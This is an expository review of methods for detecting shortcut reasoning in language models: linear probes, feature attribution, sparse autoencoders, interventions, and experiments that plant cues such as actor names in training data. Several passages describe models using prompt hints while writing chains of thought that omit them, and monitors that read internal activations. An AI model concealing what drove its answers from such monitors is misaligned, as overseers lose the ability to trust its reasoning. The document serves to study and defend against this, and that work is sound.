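# Monitoring internal representations to detect shortcut reasoning in language models

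## What counts as a shortcut, and how a monitor can look for one

A pupil who reduces 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but striking out the two threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A teacher who sees only the first answer cannot tell whether the pupil understands fractions.

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reach correct answers through shortcuts. A model may choose an answer because a word in the question often goes with it, or because the prompt contains a hint, and then write plausible reasoning that mentions neither. The model computes its answer using long lists of numbers, which researchers can record. One way to look for the shortcut is to use a white-box monitor, a program that takes these internal numbers as input, not just the text. How well this works depends a good deal on how we define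 a shortcut and what we think a successful monitor has found.

### Shortcuts and heuristics

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when they moved the shapes, because it had learned to use position. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). Telling these rules apart requires pictures for which they give different answers.

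Larger networks behave similarly. Some recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. BERT, a widely used language model of the late 2010s, could beat chance at picking the right line of argument by checking for the word "not", and fell back to chance when researchers removed cues of that kind. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) collects examples of shortcuts on questions that need several steps. To give an invented example, a model asked in which country the architect of the Sagrada Família was born can go straight from the building to "Spain" without working out who the architect was. In one set of experiments in the survey, performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when such direct routes were unavailable. Models also treat arithmetic operations as if order did not matter, so they give the same answer for 3 − 5 and 5 − 3.

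A heuristic is a simple rule of thumb inside the model's computation, and many are harmless. Geirhos and colleagues point out that ignoring some evidence can be good. For example, a network that recognises objects should ignore where in the picture the object is. Similarly, computing 99 × 37 as 3,700 − 37 avoids long multiplication, and the method works for any number in place of 37. *SenseMath* (2026) tested models on number-sense tricks, which it calls shortcuts. On four-digit problems where a trick was available, models that reasoned step by step used it in only 20 to 39 per cent of responses. Explicitly prompting them to use number sense raised this to between 68 and 86 per cent. For the more capable models, the gain in accuracy generally grew with the length of the numbers, since long calculations leave more room for mistakes. Two models with eight billion parameters gained nothing or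 got worse.

A heuristic is a shortcut only when it replaces reasoning that the task requires and its cue does not determine the answer. Detecting a heuristic therefore does not by itself show that the model's reasoning is faulty.

### The route and the account of the route

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A shortcut can corrupt the process that produces the answer, and, as a separate problem, the chain of thought can omit what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. The paper breaks this into four requirements. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its negation would disturb the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps. The explanation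 must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. The reasoning should be sound by ordinary standards. In the paper's example, a prompt about a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm also contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model may work through Pythagoras step by step and then give the perimeter as 32 without saying where the number came from.

Barez and colleagues first say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but then treat all four items in that list as jointly necessary. The looser reading is more useful for shortcuts, because a model that writes "the professor says 12, so I will go with 12" has taken a shortcut and explained itself faithfully. A faithful explanation therefore names the factors that produced the answer, whether or not they were good ones.

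Experiments often fail to separate using a shortcut from hiding it. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define shortcut reasoning as reaching an answer through a hint or loophole while producing plausible reasoning. But they label cases by the answer alone, so a response that openly credits the hint would get the same label as one that hides it.

Models often use hints without mentioning them, and an outsider can detect this by removing the hint and seeing whether the answer changes. Detection is harder when the shortcut is a memorised pattern inside the model and the written reasoning is coherent throughout. Barez and colleagues say that only white-box methods can detect this kind of shortcut, which is the main argument for examining activations.

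### What there is to read inside a model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and keeps 3,584 numbers for each token. All the numbers a model computes in this process are called its activations.

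Each token has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use,

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer *l*, aₗ is what the layer's attention block adds and mₗ is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The MLP transforms each token's vector by itself. Since the layers only ever add, the vector after layer 18 is the token's starting vector plus everything that eighteen layers have written into it. By then the last token of a prompt can hold a good deal about the whole question, so that vector is a common place to look.

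Simple tools can detect many concepts in such a vector because each concept seems to correspond to a direction, and the further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. Because each layer adds to the stream, material that an early layer wrote can remain there even if no later layer uses it.

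### Probes, attribution, features and interventions

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one activation vector h and returns a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The term w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the outer function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers collect vectors from labelled cases, such as answers that did and did not rely on a hint, and adjust w and b until p is high for the first group and low for the second. Running the trained probe takes almost no compute.

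However, a probe is easy to overfit. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) fitted probes to Qwen's 3,584 numbers using 135 labelled problem families. With that many weights and so few cases, some setting of w will almost always separate the training cases perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only the score on cases outside the training set is informative, so they trained on 134 families, scored the remaining one, and repeated this 135 times.

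Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, so even a probe with a good score of that sort may find information that the model does not use. A probe also detects only the property that someone prepared labels for.

Feature attribution scores how much each input token or internal feature contributed to the output, usually using gradients or deletions. A high score on a suspicious word suggests the model may be using a shortcut. But the scores can mislead. Methods disagree on the same input, and Sharkey and colleagues cite tests in which some gradient-based methods produced attributions that did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain.

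A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), an encoder turns the activation vector h into a long list z, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = b + Dz. The columns of D are the directions, and each direction is called an SAE feature. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number or size of the active entries. Somebody then inspects the texts on which a feature is active and proposes a label for it, such as "appeals to authority".

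A dictionary of features can help find shortcuts because it may reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. But rebuilding the model's activations from these features loses information. When researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Features can also fail to activate on cases they seem to cover. One that seems to mean "begins with e" may not activate on "elephant", because a separate elephant feature has absorbed that case, so an inactive feature does not prove that the information is missing.

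Probes, attributions and SAE features provide hypotheses about what a model uses. An intervention tests such a hypothesis by changing the activations during a run and observing the effect on the output.

- A knockout (or ablation) removes something, such as an attention head or a direction. To remove a probe's direction w, one subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it: h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.
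- Patching copies activations from one run into another. If activations from "the capital of Italy is" go into a run on "the capital of France is" and the answer turns from Paris to Rome, those activations carried the difference.
- Steering adds a multiple of some direction v, giving h + αv, and checks whether behaviour moves as expected.

Knockouts and patches can also mislead. If nothing changes after a knockout, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. If a patch changes the answer, it may have acted through a pathway that is inactive in normal running, a problem that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe in detail. With SAE features, swapping in the rebuilt vector also throws away the rebuilding error, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change, D(z′ − z), to the original vector, where z′ is the edited list.

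### How a case gets its label

All of this requires knowing which answers relied on the cue. A single answer can't show this, because a model that gives the hinted answer may have followed the hint or solved the problem. Researchers therefore use paired prompts that differ only in the suspected cue, and attribute any change in the output to that cue.

Zhang and colleagues count a case as shortcut reasoning when the model is right with the hint and wrong once they remove it. This definition is simple but somewhat rough. It misses cases where the model followed the hint on a problem it could have solved without it. If the answers are randomly sampled, it also counts some cases by chance. A model that solves a problem half the time and is unaffected by the hint will be right with it and wrong without it in a quarter of pairs of answers.

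Mishra and colleagues measure something finer. One of their physics problems asks for the kinetic energy of a 2.0 kg object that moves at 6.0 m/s, and adds that the laboratory floor has an area of 10 m². Three more versions give the floor 20, 40 and 80 m². For problems of this type a computer algebra program proves that the extra quantity is absent from the formula for the answer. Qwen answers 36 J every time, which is correct. The researchers then feed in the correct answer and read off the probability that the model gives it, so that sampling plays no part. The family's score is the largest drop from the base version to any other:

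S = max [log p(answer | base prompt) − log p(answer | altered prompt)]

From the smallest floor to the largest, the log-probability falls by 1.03 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the probability shrinks to about 36 per cent of its starting value. The researchers counted a family as sensitive if the drop was 0.5 nats or more, a threshold they fixed before training any probe.

This label picks up dependence on the cue that never shows in the answers. It is also further from what most people would call a shortcut, since a model can be uncertain about the floor area and still use the right formula. Mishra and colleagues therefore distinguish the prompt condition, the observed behaviour and the internal state, and do not say whether the model used the cue as a step in its reasoning.

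### Three claims about a monitor

A paper that reports that a probe "detects" a shortcut may be making any of three claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

1. The cue is represented: the activations reveal that the prompt contains the hint, or what the irrelevant number is.
2. The representation predicts reliance: the activations separate cases in which the cue changes the model's output from cases in which it does not.
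3. The representation causes the behaviour: changing it changes how far the model relies on the cue.

Testing whether a model's activations encode a cue is usually easy, because the cue is in the input. A probe trained on prompts with and without a hint tests only this claim. Testing whether the cue affects the model's answer requires labels from paired prompts. This second claim does not strictly presuppose the first. When Mishra and colleagues trained a probe to detect which value of the irrelevant quantity a prompt contained, it did hardly better than chance, while a probe for sensitivity did clearly better. Perhaps the sensitivity probe detects something about the problem that makes the model easy to sway, rather than the cue.

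Establishing the third claim requires interventions, and researchers disagree somewhat about whether a monitor needs that claim. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probing, but accepts probes for early detection and triage. Sharkey and colleagues allow that a merely correlated signal may be enough if the correlation holds in the cases where the monitor will run. That seems right for an alarm, but the condition is hard to meet, and shortcuts are correlations that fail to meet it. Suppose that the training prompts with hints are also longer. Length is then a confound, a property that correlates with the label and lets a probe succeed without detecting what it was meant to detect. A probe that relies on length is itself taking a shortcut, as in the stars and moons example.

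### Scoring the monitor, and a first guard

The usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). It is the chance that the monitor gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose the monitor gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three answers that relied on a hint, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that did not. The positive case has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the monitor ranks the cases backwards.

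The AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold, but it doesn't reflect how rare shortcuts are. Suppose a respectable monitor catches 80 per cent of shortcuts and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of other answers. If one answer in a hundred uses a shortcut, 10,000 answers will produce 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones.

Given enough capacity and data, a probe may also reach a high AUROC by learning the task itself, using the activations only to identify each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. The paper's probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever it occurred. Because the tags have no relation to grammar,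 a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the control task shows that the one with a hidden layer could have got much of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to identify from the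 first.

Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a given state from a chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

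*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason not to read selectivity too literally. It describes a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt. The method reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap would make it the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests made it the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that a representation contributes nothing to predicting random labels, so all success on them must come from the probe. If that were so, the probe should learn the random tags equally well from any representation.

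For shortcut monitors, the larger gap is that a control task catches a probe that memorises but not one that relies on a confound. A probe that relies on prompt length, for example, would do well on the real labels and fail on random ones, so it would appear highly selective.

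## Text classifiers with known and planted shortcuts

Testing a monitor properly requires cases where the shortcut is already known. Text classifiers, which sort texts into a few classes, provide such cases. Some learned a shortcut from ordinary training data, and researchers identified it later. For others, researchers planted a cue in the training data and checked that the model relied on it.

### Three heuristics in natural language inference

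Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, which means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor". A model can get this pair right by working out who saw whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe three heuristics of this kind. Each goes wrong on pairs like the one given here:

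- **Lexical overlap.** A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. So "The doctors visited the lawyer" would entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- **Subsequence.** A premise entails any unbroken run of its words. So "The senator near the lawyer danced" would entail "The lawyer danced".
- **Constituent.** A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. So "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would entail "The actor slept".

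These heuristics work well on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 training pairs, where 2,158 pairs support the lexical-overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. Even those 261 do little to train a model out of the heuristic, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise ("I don't care" paired with "I care"), and a model can handle these with an extra rule about negation.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set of 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the templates, but a model that follows the heuristics will always answer "entailment". BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84 per cent on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored 95 to 99 per cent where "entailment" was the right answer. Where "entailment" was the wrong answer, it scored 16 per cent on the lexical-overlap pairs,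 4 per cent on the subsequence pairs and 16 per cent on the constituent pairs. Guessing would score 50 per cent. BERT got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong.

People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers scored 76 per cent on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97 per cent. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on pairs where the heuristics give the right answer and pairs where they give the wrong one (75 and 77 per cent), so the heuristics probably do not explain their mistakes.

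Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS to 100 per cent. This may be partly because BERT learned the templates. When the researchers left out pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, but kept pairs in which it does not, BERT scored 0 per cent on the kind left out. It may have learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis, which would be a new shortcut.

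HANS evaluates only a model's answers, so a failure could mean that the model lacks the information it needs or that it has the information but doesn't use it.

### Probing BERT as the heuristics appear

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, looked for the difference in the activations of a larger, 24-layer BERT. They trained copies of it on 25 to 16,000 MNLI examples, and another on 8,000 examples each from MNLI and HANS. They turned every sentence pair into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the vector for BERT's special classification token.

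They then fitted two kinds of linear probe. One learned from the correct labels. The other used Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), which needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which the "yes" and "no" versions of a pair get opposite truth values, since only one of them can be true. The labelled probe had these average accuracies at layer 23:

| Training examples | Probe on MNLI | Probe on HANS |
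|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 100 MNLI | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 MNLI | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 8,000 MNLI | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16,000 MNLI | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 8,000 MNLI + 8,000 HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux measure reliance on the heuristics by the gap between the two columns. There is no gap before training on MNLI. It appears somewhere between 1,000 and 8,000 examples, is largest in the last five layers, and disappears with mixed training data.

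This measure is rather indirect because the probe learns to predict the correct answer, not whether BERT used a heuristic. A gap shows only that the correct answer is harder to recover on HANS. The gap also doesn't grow steadily (it is 0.15 after 8,000 examples and 0.14 after 16,000), which gives little support to the claim that more training data increases reliance on heuristics. The researchers find the drop to 0.58 hard to explain.

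After 16,000 examples, BERT's own answers on HANS were at chance, but the labelled probe reached 0.72. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that BERT keeps relevant information that it fails to use. They may be right, but each HANS template has a fixed label, so a probe that learns from labelled HANS pairs could do well just by recognising templates. CCS, which can't learn the labels this way, stayed near chance on HANS for every copy trained only on MNLI. But CCS is unstable. Its average of 0.65 on MNLI after 16,000 examples comes from two runs at 0.88 and 0.76 and three between 0.52 and 0.55.

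### When the cue and the task share a direction

A model can represent a cue without using it. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes that a cue becomes harmful when its direction in the activations lines up with the direction for the task. To measure this, he fits one linear probe for the correct label, with weights w_c, and another for the cue, with weights w_s. Their entanglement is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

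CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

Correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE) is 0 if the directions w_c and w_s are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line. For example, w_c = (1, 0) and w_s = (3, 4) give 3/5, or 0.6.

Singh trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three cues. He planted two of them in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third cue, which occurs naturally in MNLI, was the share of a hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. He sampled training sets in which high overlap usually went with entailment. He then measured what he calls the robustness gap, the difference in accuracy between test sets where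 the cue always matched the label and test sets where it was absent or uninformative.

Putting the capitalisation cue in 99 per cent of training examples reduced Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 93.2 to 49.0 per cent, and Gemma's from 91.8 to 60.2 per cent. The overlap cue had a milder effect, with a gap of 14.7 points for Llama. Capitalisation had high entanglement in the deep layers, at roughly 0.26 to 0.34 across the two models.

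Singh also added an entanglement penalty to the training objective. Accuracy without the help of the cue rose by 10 points in both models for capitalisation and overlap. It hardly changed for the speaker prefix, where entanglement was already close to zero (0.007 for Llama and 0.009 for Gemma).

Singh calls CDRE a reliable signal of harmful reliance, but he gives no correlation between CDRE and the robustness gap, and some of his results are evidence against the claim. In the run where Llama's entanglement for the speaker prefix was 0.007, its robustness gap was 14.0 points, almost the same as the 15.0 for overlap. In the earlier runs, which used less training data, the speaker-prefix gap was 30 points, yet Llama's plotted entanglement ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for both the speaker prefix and overlap. All four improvements are also exactly 10.0 points, which is odd. Entanglement may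 be a useful warning when it is high, but a low value doesn't show that a shortcut is harmless.

Shortcuts can be hard to notice during training, as one of his comparisons shows. Just Train Twice trains a model, finds the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. With the capitalisation cue, the first Llama model made only 7 errors in 10,000 examples, so there was almost nothing to reweight.

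### Attribution by hand

Singh's measure requires labels for the cue, so it only works for cues that someone already suspects. Feature attribution scores every token, so researchers can use it without suspecting a particular cue, but they must notice the suspicious tokens themselves.

Let xᵢ be the starting vector of token i, and f(x) the model's score for a class. The gradient ∇ᵢf(x) gives the rate at which f changes when each number in xᵢ changes slightly. One simple attribution is the length of this gradient, usually called the gradient norm. Another is gradient times input:

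sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Both use the gradient only at the actual input. This is a problem when the model's score has levelled off, because a token can have a large effect overall even though changing it slightly has none. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, and averages the gradients along the straight line from there to x:

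IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Suppose a review has two tokens, an actor's name and the word "good", and each token's vector is a single number. The name has x₁ = 2 and "good" has x₂ = 1. The model's score for "positive" is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.2x₂

so f(2, 1) = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Most of the score comes from the name.

Because x₁ is already above 1, raising it slightly does not change the output, so its gradient is 0. The gradient for x₂ is 0.2. Gradient times input therefore assigns 0 × 2 = 0 to the name and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to "good", so it misses the shortcut.

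For integrated gradients, we use (0, 0) as the baseline. At a fraction α of the way to the input, the point is (2α, α). The gradient for x₁ is 1 until x₁ reaches 1 at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so the name gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. The gradient for x₂ is always 0.2, so "good" gets 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The two attributions add up to 1.2, which is f(2, 1) − f(0, 0). Attributions from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

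But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), the gradient for x₁ is 0 along the whole path, so the name gets zero attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain sets of axioms, but that each set fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance.

### Planting a shortcut to test the attribution

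Attribution methods can disagree sharply. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that contains the name "Eastwood". For the same BERT model, the gradient norm ranked this word highest in the sentence, integrated gradients ranked it in the middle, and gradient times input ranked it lowest. LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in output, also ranked it lowest. A developer would learn very little from these rankings about whether the model relies on actors' names.

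To find out which methods are right, one needs a model whose important tokens are known. Bastings and colleagues created such models by adding artificial examples to three datasets, which made each dataset 20 per cent larger. The artificial examples contained invented tokens that determined the label in one of three ways:

- a single token gave the label
- a token gave the label only if a second token was also present
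- the order of two tokens gave the label

The researchers then checked that the models had learned the rule. On a test set where only the invented tokens predicted the label, models trained with the artificial examples scored at least 99.7 per cent, while models trained on the original data scored 50. So the invented tokens must have been what mattered, and a good attribution method should rank them at the top. Precision is the share of top places that they fill, counting one place for the single-token rule and two for the others. On IMDB film reviews, the precision was as follows, for BERT and for an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads words in sequence):

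| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 deletions | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

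The gradient norm, which other researchers had sometimes dismissed as too crude, was the best method for BERT and the worst or nearly the worst for the LSTM on two-token rules. Gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM but often missed it in BERT.

Small configuration choices also changed precision a lot. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline instead of zero raised integrated gradients from 0.59 to 0.99 on the single-token rule, while using the padding token lowered it to 0.28. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient, rather than taking its length, reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the datasets. So a claim that attribution does or doesn't find a shortcut means little without the model and exact configuration.

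### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, though in image classifiers rather than text classifiers. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it switched more than 85 per cent of other images to that class, and as normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue.

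The researchers then compared attribution maps, using a measure of image similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, integrated gradients gave these results:

- **The cue is known.** For networks that relied on the tag, the map's similarity to an ideal map highlighting only the tag was 0.67.
- **False alarms.** For normal networks looking at tagged images, similarity to that same ideal map was still 0.46. The method partly highlighted a tag that the network ignored.
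- **The cue is unknown.** On images without the tag, maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35.

Adebayo and colleagues treat the last comparison as evidence that the maps wouldn't alert anyone to the problem. The score of 0.35 is less clear evidence, because their own rule of thumb classes it as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has no normal network for comparison and wouldn't know what the difference meant. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, another gradient-based method, which makes the conclusion easier to accept for that method. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

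They also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a cue and people did not know about possible cues, the median rating was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. When people knew what to look for, the median was still 3 with gradient-based maps and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which tests how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues, and proposes a different measure for comparing them.

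### From the token to the attention heads

Both of those tests look only at the network's inputs and outputs. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, also planted a cue, but then traced it through the model. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify excerpts from film reviews. They inserted one of two actors' names into 72 of the training reviews, or 0.3 per cent. One name appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones.

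That was enough to mislead the model. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 per cent with the original names to 54 per cent with the "bad" actor's name. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70 per cent to 33 per cent with the "good" actor's name. When 1 per cent of the training data contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers patched in activations from runs with a neutral name. The first MLP layer mattered, as did a few attention heads in the last layers, which copy information from one token to another. Apparently the early layer retrieves what the model has learned about the name, and the late heads copy this to the final token as evidence for a label. Copying the activations along this route from runs with the "bad" actor into runs with a neutral name reproduced 57 per cent of the accuracy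 loss on positive reviews.

They built an attribution method on this finding. Head-based Token Attribution selects the heads that push strongly towards one label, and gives token i the score

HTAᵢ = Σ Aᵢ · LD(xᵢW)

where the sum runs over the selected heads, Aᵢ is how much the head attends to token i, xᵢ is that token's vector on entering the head's layer, W is the matrix the head applies to what it copies, and LD is the resulting difference between the scores for the two labels. The task was to distinguish planted names from random ones. By AUROC, the new method and LIME were about equally good, and both were better than integrated gradients. The new method separated the two groups of scores more widely, which makes it easier to choose a threshold, and it needed one run of the model where LIME needed 3,000.

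Eshuijs and colleagues then switched off the selected heads. The average accuracy loss from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than a point. This is good evidence that the heads cause the behaviour. Nearly all of the remaining loss was on negative reviews with the "good" actor, where accuracy was still 11 points lower than with the original names.

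### Do the old results hold for large generative models?

BERT gives each text one label, but a generative model writes an answer token by token, and each token depends on the ones before it. A single attribution is therefore not enough to explain the answer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that gradients computed across many generation steps can accumulate noise. Deleting words can instead leave incoherent text unlike anything the model saw in training.

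*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithful attribution in a way that rules out both problems. The scores must predict the effect of intervening on the input, and the interventions must produce inputs of a kind the model was trained to handle. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and deletion methods generally fail the second.

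*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a planted test on larger models. It gave models with 2 to 27 billion parameters a list of examples that fit two rules, plus one example that settles which rule is right. For instance, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters", while "vvv → vvvvv" fits only "add two letters", so the correct answer for "i" is "iii", not "ii". A good attribution method should rank the deciding example at or near the top.

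Deleting each example in turn worked best, but the design almost guarantees this, since the problem has no definite answer without the deciding example. Among the other methods, the plain gradient norm often did better than integrated gradients, much as it had for BERT. No method worked consistently across tasks and models, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt. As models got larger, gradient-based methods generally did worse, while asking the model which example was most informative worked better. Ye and colleagues trained the models on each task first and considered only correct answers, so identifying the deciding example is probably harder in ordinary use.

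The best method also varies with the model. *Noiser* (2025) compares ten attribution methods on models with up to 9 billion parameters. On one of its tasks, integrated gradients scored higher than gradient times input for Llama 3 8B (3.72 against 2.08, where higher is better) but lower for Llama 3.2 1B (1.31 against 1.73). The evaluation can also favour particular methods. Many tests keep or delete tokens according to their scores, so a method whose scores are larger on average may keep more of the text. The Controlled Retained Information paper tries to correct for this.

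The finding that single tokens are the easy case also seems to hold. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), several attribution methods did well on Llama 3.1 8B when one short span contained the answer, as in factual questions and reading comprehension. Only the paper's own method also stayed faithful on film reviews, where the evidence is more spread out.

When a model writes out its reasoning, the prompt may affect the final answer mainly through the sentences in between, a problem that didn't arise in the BERT tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore traces influence from the prompt through each generated sentence to the answer. On two models with 8 billion parameters, this improved all five underlying attribution methods in each of 40 comparisons. The tests deleted sentences from the prompt and measured how quickly the original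 output became less likely. This shows whether the method finds influential text, but not whether that influence was legitimate.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies failures on realistic benchmarks rather than artificial tasks. It attributes the difference in score between two possible output tokens to the input and to internal states. Realistic failures are more relevant, but nobody planted their causes, so the attributions can't be checked against a known answer.

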